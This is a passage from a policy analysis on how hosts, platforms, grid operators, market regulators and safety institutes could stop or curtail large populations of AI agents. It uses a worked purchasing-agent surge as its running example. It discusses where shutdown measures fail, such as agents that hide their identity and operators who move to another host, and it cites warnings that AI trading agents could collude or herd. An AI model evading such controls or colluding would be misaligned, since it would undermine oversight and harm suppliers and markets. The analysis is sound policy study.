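Agents also depend on the companies that run the websites where they act. An agent that cancels an order usually does so on a website, and the website's owner can refuse the request without knowing which model produced it or whose computers the model ran on.

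### The argument for compute hosts

The idea of using hosts to enforce rules on AI owes much to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper's starting point is that advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies own that many. A government that deals with those few companies can reach the many AI firms that rent from them. Banks already do a similar job under money-laundering rules by checking who their customers are, keeping records and holding up suspicious payments.

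Heim and colleagues give hosts four jobs. As securers, hosts protect a customer's model from theft. As record keepers, they log who used how much computing power so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As verifiers, they check a customer's claims, for example that it trained several small models rather than one large model that it should have reported. As enforcers, they withhold computing power from customers who break the rules. A host could cut off a customer completely or curtail its use, in much the same sense as on the grid, by slowing its access, switching off one workload or reducing the number of chips available.

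The proposal was mainly about companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars training very large models. Training takes weeks or months, which gives a host time to ask questions and wait for a regulator's answer, but the purchasing agents finish in 20 minutes. Heim and colleagues also excluded ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider, and the two clouds use such services to serve their 90,000 agents. These services are easier to control in one respect, because a host that runs the model itself knows which model it is.

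### What a host can measure

When a deployer rents bare machines, the host knows who pays, which chips the customer has and for how long. It can also measure how hard the chips are working, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. Heim and colleagues judged that this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Training typically keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, exchanging data mostly with each other. During inference, the load rises and falls with demand, and more of the traffic goes to the outside world.

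The host cannot tell from these measurements what an agent is doing or which model the customer runs. A request to cancel an order and a request for a soup recipe are both a few kilobytes of encrypted text. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as highly feasible and already common, but they rated acting against a particular model as impossible at present unless the host looks at the customer's code or data.

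A cloud host controls the machines, so it might be able to inspect what its customers run, but customers pay for the assurance that it won't. Some now buy a stronger assurance called confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts its working memory with keys that the host does not hold. The host then can't read that memory, even if it wants to or is ordered to.

Confidential computing might also help a regulator. A chip that supports it can issue a signed statement of exactly what software it has loaded, so a customer could prove which model it was running without showing anyone its data. Heim and colleagues hoped that research along these lines would make detailed checks possible. However, the customer would need a reason to offer the proof, and the proof would not show what the model's agents were doing.

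### Open-weight models and private machines

The case for relying on hosts is strongest when agents run on open-weight models. Once a developer has released a model's files, it can't stop agents by cutting off access to the model. The deployer can switch off its own agents, but it may be unaware of the problem or unwilling to act, or an intruder may have taken over its machines. The host may then be the only party able to stop the agents. It can do so without knowing which model they use, because shutting down the rented machines stops everything running on them.

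That is also the drawback, because "everything" may include the customer's website and payroll. A determined operator can also move to another host. Copying 500 gigabytes of model files takes a little over an hour at one gigabit per second, and about seven minutes at ten. The new host may not know that the old one has just removed the customer. Heim and colleagues foresaw that AI developers might split their work among several hosts to avoid scrutiny, and wanted standard reports that someone could combine.

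Cloud hosts cannot control agents that run on private machines. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 15 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte, and fits on a single high-end gaming card. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of some leading open-weight models, needs around 500 gigabytes and a server that costs as much as a house, so many deployers would rent one. Hosts can therefore probably control a larger share of the strongest open-weight agents than of the weak ones. However, large companies also own such servers, and as small models improve, it becomes easier to run a capable agent without a host.

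### The rules on rented chips

Governments have so far focused more on who rents chips than on what agents do with them. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, called for American hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department had finalized the rule. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to large domestic customers.

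On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, released a narrower rule to close a gap in its controls on AI chips. For several years, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours became some of the largest importers of such chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule is "interim final", which means that it takes effect while the public can still comment on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

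Under the main test described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company that is headquartered in a listed country or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, and it includes computing rented through a middleman. The list has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). TechCrunch estimates that 12 million units is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

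Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already providing more than this must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date. The rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027. BIS also expects suppliers to find out how an overseas data centre checks its own customers and to record the answer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

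The legal basis for applying export rules to rented computing may be weak. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside those rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had pressed for a new statute to cover remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS now maintains that its ban on supplying such companies has covered rented computing since 2023. Congress may settle the matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, possibly including a permanent ban on China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

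The rule is a useful precedent for a balancing authority because it obliges companies along a long commercial chain to ask who is using the chips at the far end, which no one had to do before. But the question is about ownership, so an American deployer with half a million badly behaved agents in Ohio would need no licence. Neither the threshold nor the 90-day deadline relates to how fast a host can stop them.

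### The grid operator's switch in Texas

Large data centres in Texas can be shut off from the grid, but only for electrical reasons. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers that can draw 75 MW or more. Utility Dive reported that data centres and other large users that are not critical must accept curtailment during firm load shedding, the last step of a grid emergency, if they connect after the end of 2025. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes this as a remote disconnection that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, can use when the grid is under extreme stress.

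The law also requires ERCOT to set up a service through which large users agree to reduce their demand with at least 24 hours' notice, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that when a large load is built beside an existing power station, the connection must include a "kill switch" under ERCOT's control.

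Texas had a practical reason to act. In *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*, Brown, Gerbas and Irvin (2025) report that customers wanting to connect 205,000 MW of large loads were waiting in ERCOT's queue by October 2025, up from 56,000 MW a year earlier. Data centres made up 70% of the queue. The state's utility commission was still drafting the detailed rules when they wrote.

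ERCOT's switch for disconnecting data centres would work badly as an emergency brake for AI. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw perhaps 1.4 kW, so a 75 MW site could run some 50,000 chips for a great many customers, and cutting it off would stop far more than one agent population. It might also fail to stop the agents, because data centres can keep computing on backup power, as those in Virginia did in July 2024. Disconnection would still relieve the grid, which is all the law requires. ERCOT also has no authority to disconnect a site because of what its computers are doing.

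### How platforms recognise and refuse agents

A platform has almost the opposite view from a host. It cannot see the chips or the model, but it sees each action as it arrives, such as an order, a payment or a change to code. Platforms have also been trying to keep out unwanted software for decades. Shops look for visitors who click too fast or too regularly, or who connect from data centre addresses, and give them a puzzle or turn them away. These methods are guesswork, and they are harder to apply when an agent works inside a customer's own browser and logs in with the customer's password.

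Signed web requests replace some of the guesswork. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the other key, which is kept secret, and the signature covers the name of the site being visited and the signature's expiry time. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. If it is valid, the request came from someone who holds the company's secret key. A copied request will not work on another site or after the signature expires. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has promoted the method since 2025, and OpenAI adopted it for its ChatGPT agent that year.

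A valid signature identifies the operator, so a site can limit one operator's agents without affecting anyone else's. The signature does not show which model is behind the agent or whether the agent is behaving sensibly.

Payment networks have gone a step further, because they already decide who may take part. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop, and the signature indicates whether the agent is browsing or intends to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from earlier that year, replaces the customer's card number with a token tied to a particular agent, and the customer can limit what the agent may spend. The network or the customer's bank can suspend the token and leave the card working, which is probably the closest thing to a selective switch among the controls in this area. But it works only on card payments,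 and many businesses pay their suppliers by bank transfer weeks after the order.

Code hosts mostly rely on limits. GitHub, the largest, generally allows an account 5,000 automated requests an hour, and far fewer if the requests create something, such as a comment or a proposed change. The owners of a public project can also shut out newcomers for a fixed period, from a day to six months. The restriction then lapses automatically, a feature that would also be useful in curtailments on a power grid. But this protects only one project at a time, and an agent that is shut out can move on to another.

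### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

The legal basis for refusing agents is under dispute in California. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Browsers also send each site a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the dispute centres on Perplexity's choice not to use a string that would reveal an active assistant. With such a string, Amazon could have blocked the assistant.

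Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against the assistant in March 2026, but stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

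The court based its ruling on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, which the judges took to mean a person, and they classed the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly; the user's browser did, so they reasoned that the user had gained access. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

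That technical detail may matter a great deal, because the court could well rule differently on an agent that runs in its maker's data centre and contacts the shop from there. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the panel noted the limits of its holding. In 2016, the same court had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to have messages sent inside Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The August judges distinguished that case partly because nobody in it had examined the meaning of "access".

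*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and Amazon has turned to those rules. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing. If so, Amazon recognised it anyway, which suggests that a large platform can block a well-known agent without a court order, even when the agent does not identify itself.

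Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on the amended case on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. The latest ruling, which Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, removed part of the suit but allowed Amazon to pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The ruling did not decide whether Perplexity broke the law.

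Amazon's motives also matter to anyone who would give platforms a public role. It has raised security concerns, but it also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and it sells its own AI agents. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents don't look at its advertising. In either case, Amazon was controlling access to its own shop for its own reasons. It might block a competitor's harmless agent and admit a harmful one that spends a lot. Nothing obliges it to consider suppliers, rival shops or the market as a whole. The dispute also gives agents' makers a reason to avoid signed requests, since an agent that identifies itself is easier to block.

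### The purchasing agents at the host and on the platform

In the purchasing case, suppose 20,000 of the 30,000 open-weight agents run on rented machines and the other 10,000 run on their deployers' own machines. The table shows what would happen if the provider and every host stopped their agents five minutes after the news.

| Where the agents run | Agents | Orders cancelled if nobody acts | Orders cancelled if hosts and provider act at minute 5 |
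|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | 180,000 | 90,000 | 22,500 |
| The same model through two clouds | 90,000 | 45,000 | 11,250 |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Open-weight model on deployers' own machines | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 150,000 | 41,250 |

The supplier's loss would fall to $82.5 million, half of what it would be if the provider acted alone. Most of the improvement comes from the two clouds, which could slow or refuse calls to that one model. But they would find the surge as hard to notice as the provider would, because at ten calls per cancellation it adds 375 calls a second, split between two very large companies.

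The third row of the table is optimistic. If each call keeps one chip busy for half a second, the 20,000 agents on rented machines occupy about 42 extra chips during the surge. At 200 agents per deployer, those chips serve 100 customers, and each host would have to identify its share of those customers among thousands. The supplier knows which buyers have cancelled and could pass on their names, but is unlikely to do so within five minutes. A host that got the list would still have to shut down whole machines, including anything else the firms were running on them.

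A platform could detect the surge much more easily. Suppose the supplier takes half its orders through one online marketplace. The marketplace would then receive 3,750 cancellations a minute, all aimed at a single seller, from agents on every kind of model and machine, including the private ones that no host can reach. It could catch them without any knowledge of AI by using a simple rule that holds cancellations for an hour whenever a seller's rate goes far above normal. If the rule took effect at minute 5, it would hold 56,250 cancellations and limit the total to 93,750, worth $187.5 million. The provider's complete stop did only a little better, at $165 million.

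The marketplace may not be willing to do this. Its terms may let buyers cancel until the goods ship, and if the report about the supplier is true, buyers will want to know why the marketplace held them to their orders. Meanwhile, their agents may cancel by email, or order replacements from another site and leave the buyers with two lots of goods. The other half of the orders never passes through the marketplace.

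This example is also a favorable one, because a single large supplier receives all the cancellations. If the news concerned a whole industry, and the same 150,000 cancellations were spread across 500 small suppliers with their own websites, each would receive about 300 in 20 minutes. Each could refuse them or let them through, but wouldn't know that the other 499 had the same problem.

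## What market regulators already do with automated traders

American stock exchanges have solved a version of the 500 suppliers' problem. The same share trades on more than a dozen exchanges, so if only one paused trading in it, sellers could use another. Regulators therefore had the exchanges adopt common rules, and a steep enough fall in prices now stops trading on all of them at once, whether people or programs are selling.

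On one view, this makes finance the nearest working counterpart to a balancing authority for software. Financial regulators have a signal that everyone can read, a switch that works within seconds, and legal power over the firms that use the market. On this view, regulators in other sectors should copy the design for the AI agents in their own fields, without creating a new body. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) raises the narrower possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

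### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Much of the present system dates from the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., with share prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated together and found that September that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

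In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

No rule at the time paused trading in an individual stock across all exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. The market-wide halt then in force was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones average, which fell about 9% at its worst.

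People still argue about what caused the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to it, and he later pleaded guilty to related offences. The five-second pause may not fully explain the recovery, but it shows that a market, like a grid, can interrupt a disturbance before anyone understands it.

### Market-wide halts and price bands

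Within weeks, regulators introduced a trial rule that paused trading in a large stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made those rules permanent.

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three thresholds for halting trading when the S&P 500 falls below its previous day's close. The two lower thresholds apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. When the index crosses a threshold, each exchange stops trading under its own copy of the same rule, and off-exchange dealers stop too, without an official having to decide. These halts happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

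Price bands for single stocks have replaced the trial rule. Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the past five minutes. In the middle of the day, the band for such a stock is 5% either way, so nobody may trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to $47.50, the stock enters what the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) calls a limit state. If buyers don't take up the offers at that price within 15 seconds, and sellers don't withdraw them, the company's main listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

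| Control | What sets it off | Who acts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% | Every US stock and options exchange | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | Every US stock and options exchange | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20%, at any time of day | Every US stock and options exchange | Rest of the day |
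| Single-stock pause | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | The stock's main exchange | 5 minutes, or 10 if extended |
| Broker's pre-trade limit | An order breaks a limit set in advance | The broker's own system | The order never reaches the market |
| European kill function | The firm or the trading venue sees an emergency | The firm or the venue | Until staff allow trading again |

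*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, gives the market-wide halt times. In 2026 the SEC also approved price bands for overnight trading, before some exchanges extended their hours.

The price bands suggest a way to oversee AI agents even though nobody knows how many cancelled orders would be the right number. Nobody knows the right price of a share either, so the bands use the last five minutes as a baseline, and trading pauses when the price moves suddenly and far from it. If the news justifies a lower price, the price can still fall to that level when trading resumes.

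Rules that halt trading can add to the disruption they are meant to limit. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges declared nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not work out that value while so many stocks were paused. China had a worse failure in January 2016 with a scheme that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that sellers apparently rushed to sell before the market reached the second. On the scheme's fourth day, the market shut in under half an hour, and the authorities suspended the scheme that evening.

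### Broker limits and the failure of Knight Capital

Unlike a halt, which applies to everyone, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to one firm's orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC proposed it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (January 2010), before the flash crash, because trading had become so fast and brokers were letting customers send orders straight to the exchanges.

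Under the rule, the broker's system must reject any order that would take the customer past a credit limit or the broker past a capital limit, any order whose price or size looks like a mistake, and any order for a security that the customer may not trade. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade. The SEC requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer such as a hedge fund can't switch them off.

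Knight Capital, one of the largest American share dealers, broke the rule just over a year after most of it took effect. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed one. An old program on that server started running and kept sending orders, because its check for whether it had bought or sold enough no longer worked. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

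Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but the emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. While trying to fix the fault, staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

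The market-wide halt did not help, because Knight was buying some stocks while selling others and the index hardly moved. A control based on one total can miss a fault whose effects offset each other. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. In 2014 the agency adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central systems to test their technology and report failures but does not cover most brokers.

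Knight's fine was under 3% of its loss, so its main reason for better controls was that it could lose its own money. Whoever deploys a purchasing agent has no such reason, since most of the harm falls on the supplier.

### The European kill function

European rules put more weight on being able to stop trading. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every venue it uses. To cancel selectively, it must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Its systems must also switch off a strategy that has run more than a set number of times until a named member of staff turns it back on, which would probably have stopped Knight early.

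Trading venues need a kill function too. A venue can cancel a firm's orders if the firm has lost control of its systems and asks for this, or after the venue has suspended the firm. Markets Media's *Market Access Rule the Critical Test for Compliance* explains that a firm that gives its clients direct electronic access must also prevent trading that could contribute to a disorderly market.

A kill function has limits that matter for AI agents. It cancels only unfilled orders, so completed trades stand. It also works one firm at a time, so if a thousand firms ran similar agents, each firm would have to decide to use it.

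### AI agents that trade alike

The best experimental evidence on that danger is recent. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divided each simulated trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out as the number of traders grows. If they move together, some of the variation stays:

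Var(average remainder) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so adding more models of the same kinds could remove only about half of the variance. More capable pairs of models acted more alike. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference, which is a problem for any plan that relies on each provider watching its own agents.

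Acting alike was not harmful in itself. In a simulated market for one asset, prices were closer to the true value when there were more AI traders. Every agent then received the same commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

This resembles a false report about a supplier, but part of the effect may have come from agents obeying the commentary's instruction to trade on the lower figure. The evidence is also limited, since each market contained only one AI model and each condition ran only three times. Other laboratory work has found that language models follow the crowd less than people do and rely more on their own information, although instructions to maximise profit can make them herd. Ross and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold outside finance.

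Financial authorities take the risks from AI trading agents seriously but have little to measure yet. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that he saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

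The numbers behind that judgement come from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. A survey of this kind also can't show how many of those agents run on similar models or hold similar positions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators from the main economies, had already acknowledged in 2024 that limited data made the risks hard to monitor, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*.

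Simulations may fill some of the gap. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank to compare AI portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and to identify what makes the AI managers act alike. The Bank of England is also running scenario exercises. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Bank told Parliament in April that its tests would concentrate on herding that could deepen a sell-off. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that in October the Bank was still only considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance. Logos was launched only in June, so regulators are discussing safeguards before they know how large the problem is.

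Some financial surges would bypass exchanges. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023 without the help of such agents. Deposits have no published price that would fall as a warning, and a bank that suspends withdrawals may frighten customers of other banks.

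### Whether the design works outside finance

A trading halt depends on trades passing through a few venues, or at least through firms that must obey the same halt. It also depends on the venues publishing prices that everyone can see, and on a short pause rarely causing physical harm.

| What the agents do | Few venues? | Public signal? | Safe to pause briefly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade shares | Yes | Yes, prices within a fraction of a second | Usually |
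| Buy supplies | Partly: some orders use marketplaces, others go by email or direct link | Rarely, since most contracts are private | Often, but not for medicines or fresh food |
| Screen job applicants | Partly: large job sites and recruitment software | No | For a day or so |
| Answer customers | No, each company runs its own service | No | Not if someone is reporting a gas leak or a stolen card |
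| Write code | Partly: a few large code hosts | Partly, for public projects | Usually, but not for an urgent security fix |

Coding agents fit the design best. A code host could count automated changes across all its projects and hold them when the number rises sharply. Someone would still have to decide which changes were urgent, and a high count does not mean the code is bad.

Market regulation is a poor model for hiring for a different reason. The likely harm is a thousand employers' agents rejecting the same kind of applicant month after month, so there is no surge to halt. A regulator would do better to compare decisions afterwards and order changes, as it could with a biased human recruiter. The model barely fits customer service, because the agents operate through thousands of separate companies and stopping them could be the most dangerous response.

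Another advantage in finance is that exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades, as they did after the flash crash. But nobody can restore a cancelled supply order as it was once the supplier has sent its drivers home and sold its stock to someone else.

### Firms answer for their software

Apart from trading halts, regulators rely on holding the firm responsible, whatever software it uses. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall warned heads of trading in 2024 that they would answer for AI trading agents that went wrong. According to Legal 500, the FCA likewise expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, and its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told members of Parliament in October 2026 that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses.

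The FSB has turned the principle into 12 recommended practices for financial firms, though it cannot compel anyone to follow them. In a June 2026 draft, it suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold, and treating agents as "synthetic employees", according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In the final text in October, the FSB recommends that firms define when an agent must seek approval, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports. The FSB dropped the comparison with employees because agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

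Holding firms responsible for their agents covers an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's own machine as fully as any other, which controls on models and clouds do not. But this approach depends on each firm's own conduct, and the Bank's committee accepts that agents could cause a surge of withdrawals or selling even when every one of them works as intended. Each firm's senior manager could then truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong at their firm. Breeden also doubts that firms can keep a human in the loop for every action, and says that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents.

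Britain's critical third parties regime lets regulators oversee suppliers on which the financial system depends, which might include AI and cloud firms. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the powers were unused. The government said it expected to choose the first companies by the end of the year.

### The purchasing agents and the supplier's shares

Suppose the supplier's shares trade in New York at $50, and the news report pushes them to the bottom of their band within a minute. Fifteen seconds later the exchange pauses trading in them for five minutes. During the pause the purchasing agents cancel another 37,500 orders, worth $75 million, because the pause applies only to share trading. By minute 20 the supplier has lost $300 million of business, the same as it would have without the pause. The market-wide halt would not trigger. If the supplier made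 up 0.01% of the S&P 500, a fall in its shares to zero would lower the index by only 0.01%.

The stock market might still help indirectly. Listed companies normally have to respond quickly when a rumour moves their shares, and the exchange can keep trading stopped until they do. If the supplier denied the report at minute 10 and every agent read and believed the denial at once, the remaining 75,000 orders would survive. That protection would come from disclosure rules, which don't apply to a supplier with no listed shares.

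Copying the broker rule looks more promising than copying the halt. The 300,000 agents belong to 1,500 deployers with 200 agents each, and each deployer cancels 100 orders. If the law required every deployer's system to stop after 40 cancellations with one supplier in an hour until a person approved the rest, the total without human approval would be 60,000 cancellations, worth $120 million. Nobody would need to detect the surge or know which models were involved. If the report turned out to be true, each deployer would have 60 cancellations to approve by hand, which would take perhaps an hour.

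The SEC can impose limits on automated traders because their orders reach an exchange only through firms it regulates. A company needs no licence to order chairs or cancel the order, and no regulator supervises how it does so. A legislature would have to create a duty to limit such orders and decide who enforces it.

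## Safety institutes and government shutdown orders

Several governments have looked for power over AI models themselves, which would spare them from writing rules for every company that uses them. Usually one office tests models and reports on them, while other officials hold any power to withdraw a model from its users, and may rely on a law written for another purpose. In Britain and the United States, the government staff who know most about how a model behaves can't order anyone to switch it off.

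### Offices that test models

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and research ways to make models safer. The government said at the outset that the institute was not a regulator. No Act of Parliament entitles it to access models, so it depends on agreements with developers.

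Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to be the industry's main government contact for testing, work on voluntary standards, and assess national security risks from American and foreign models. CAISI can't demand a model or delay its release either.

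Voluntary access can still allow extensive testing. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the British institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Such tests are of limited use to a balancing authority because they take place before most deployers have the model. Testers also usually look for things that one copy could do. They could instead give a thousand copies the same news report and count how many cancel an order, much as Ross and colleagues did with trading decisions. That would be a useful forecast, and an institute may be the best place to produce it. But neither institute receives live data on what agents do after release, so neither would know if the forecast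 was coming true.

Having no powers may help an institute get access to unfinished models, because a company has less to fear from showing a model to people who can't ban it. How much this helps is unclear, and it helps only while access is voluntary. Bank supervisors have both strong powers and excellent access, because banks must let them in.

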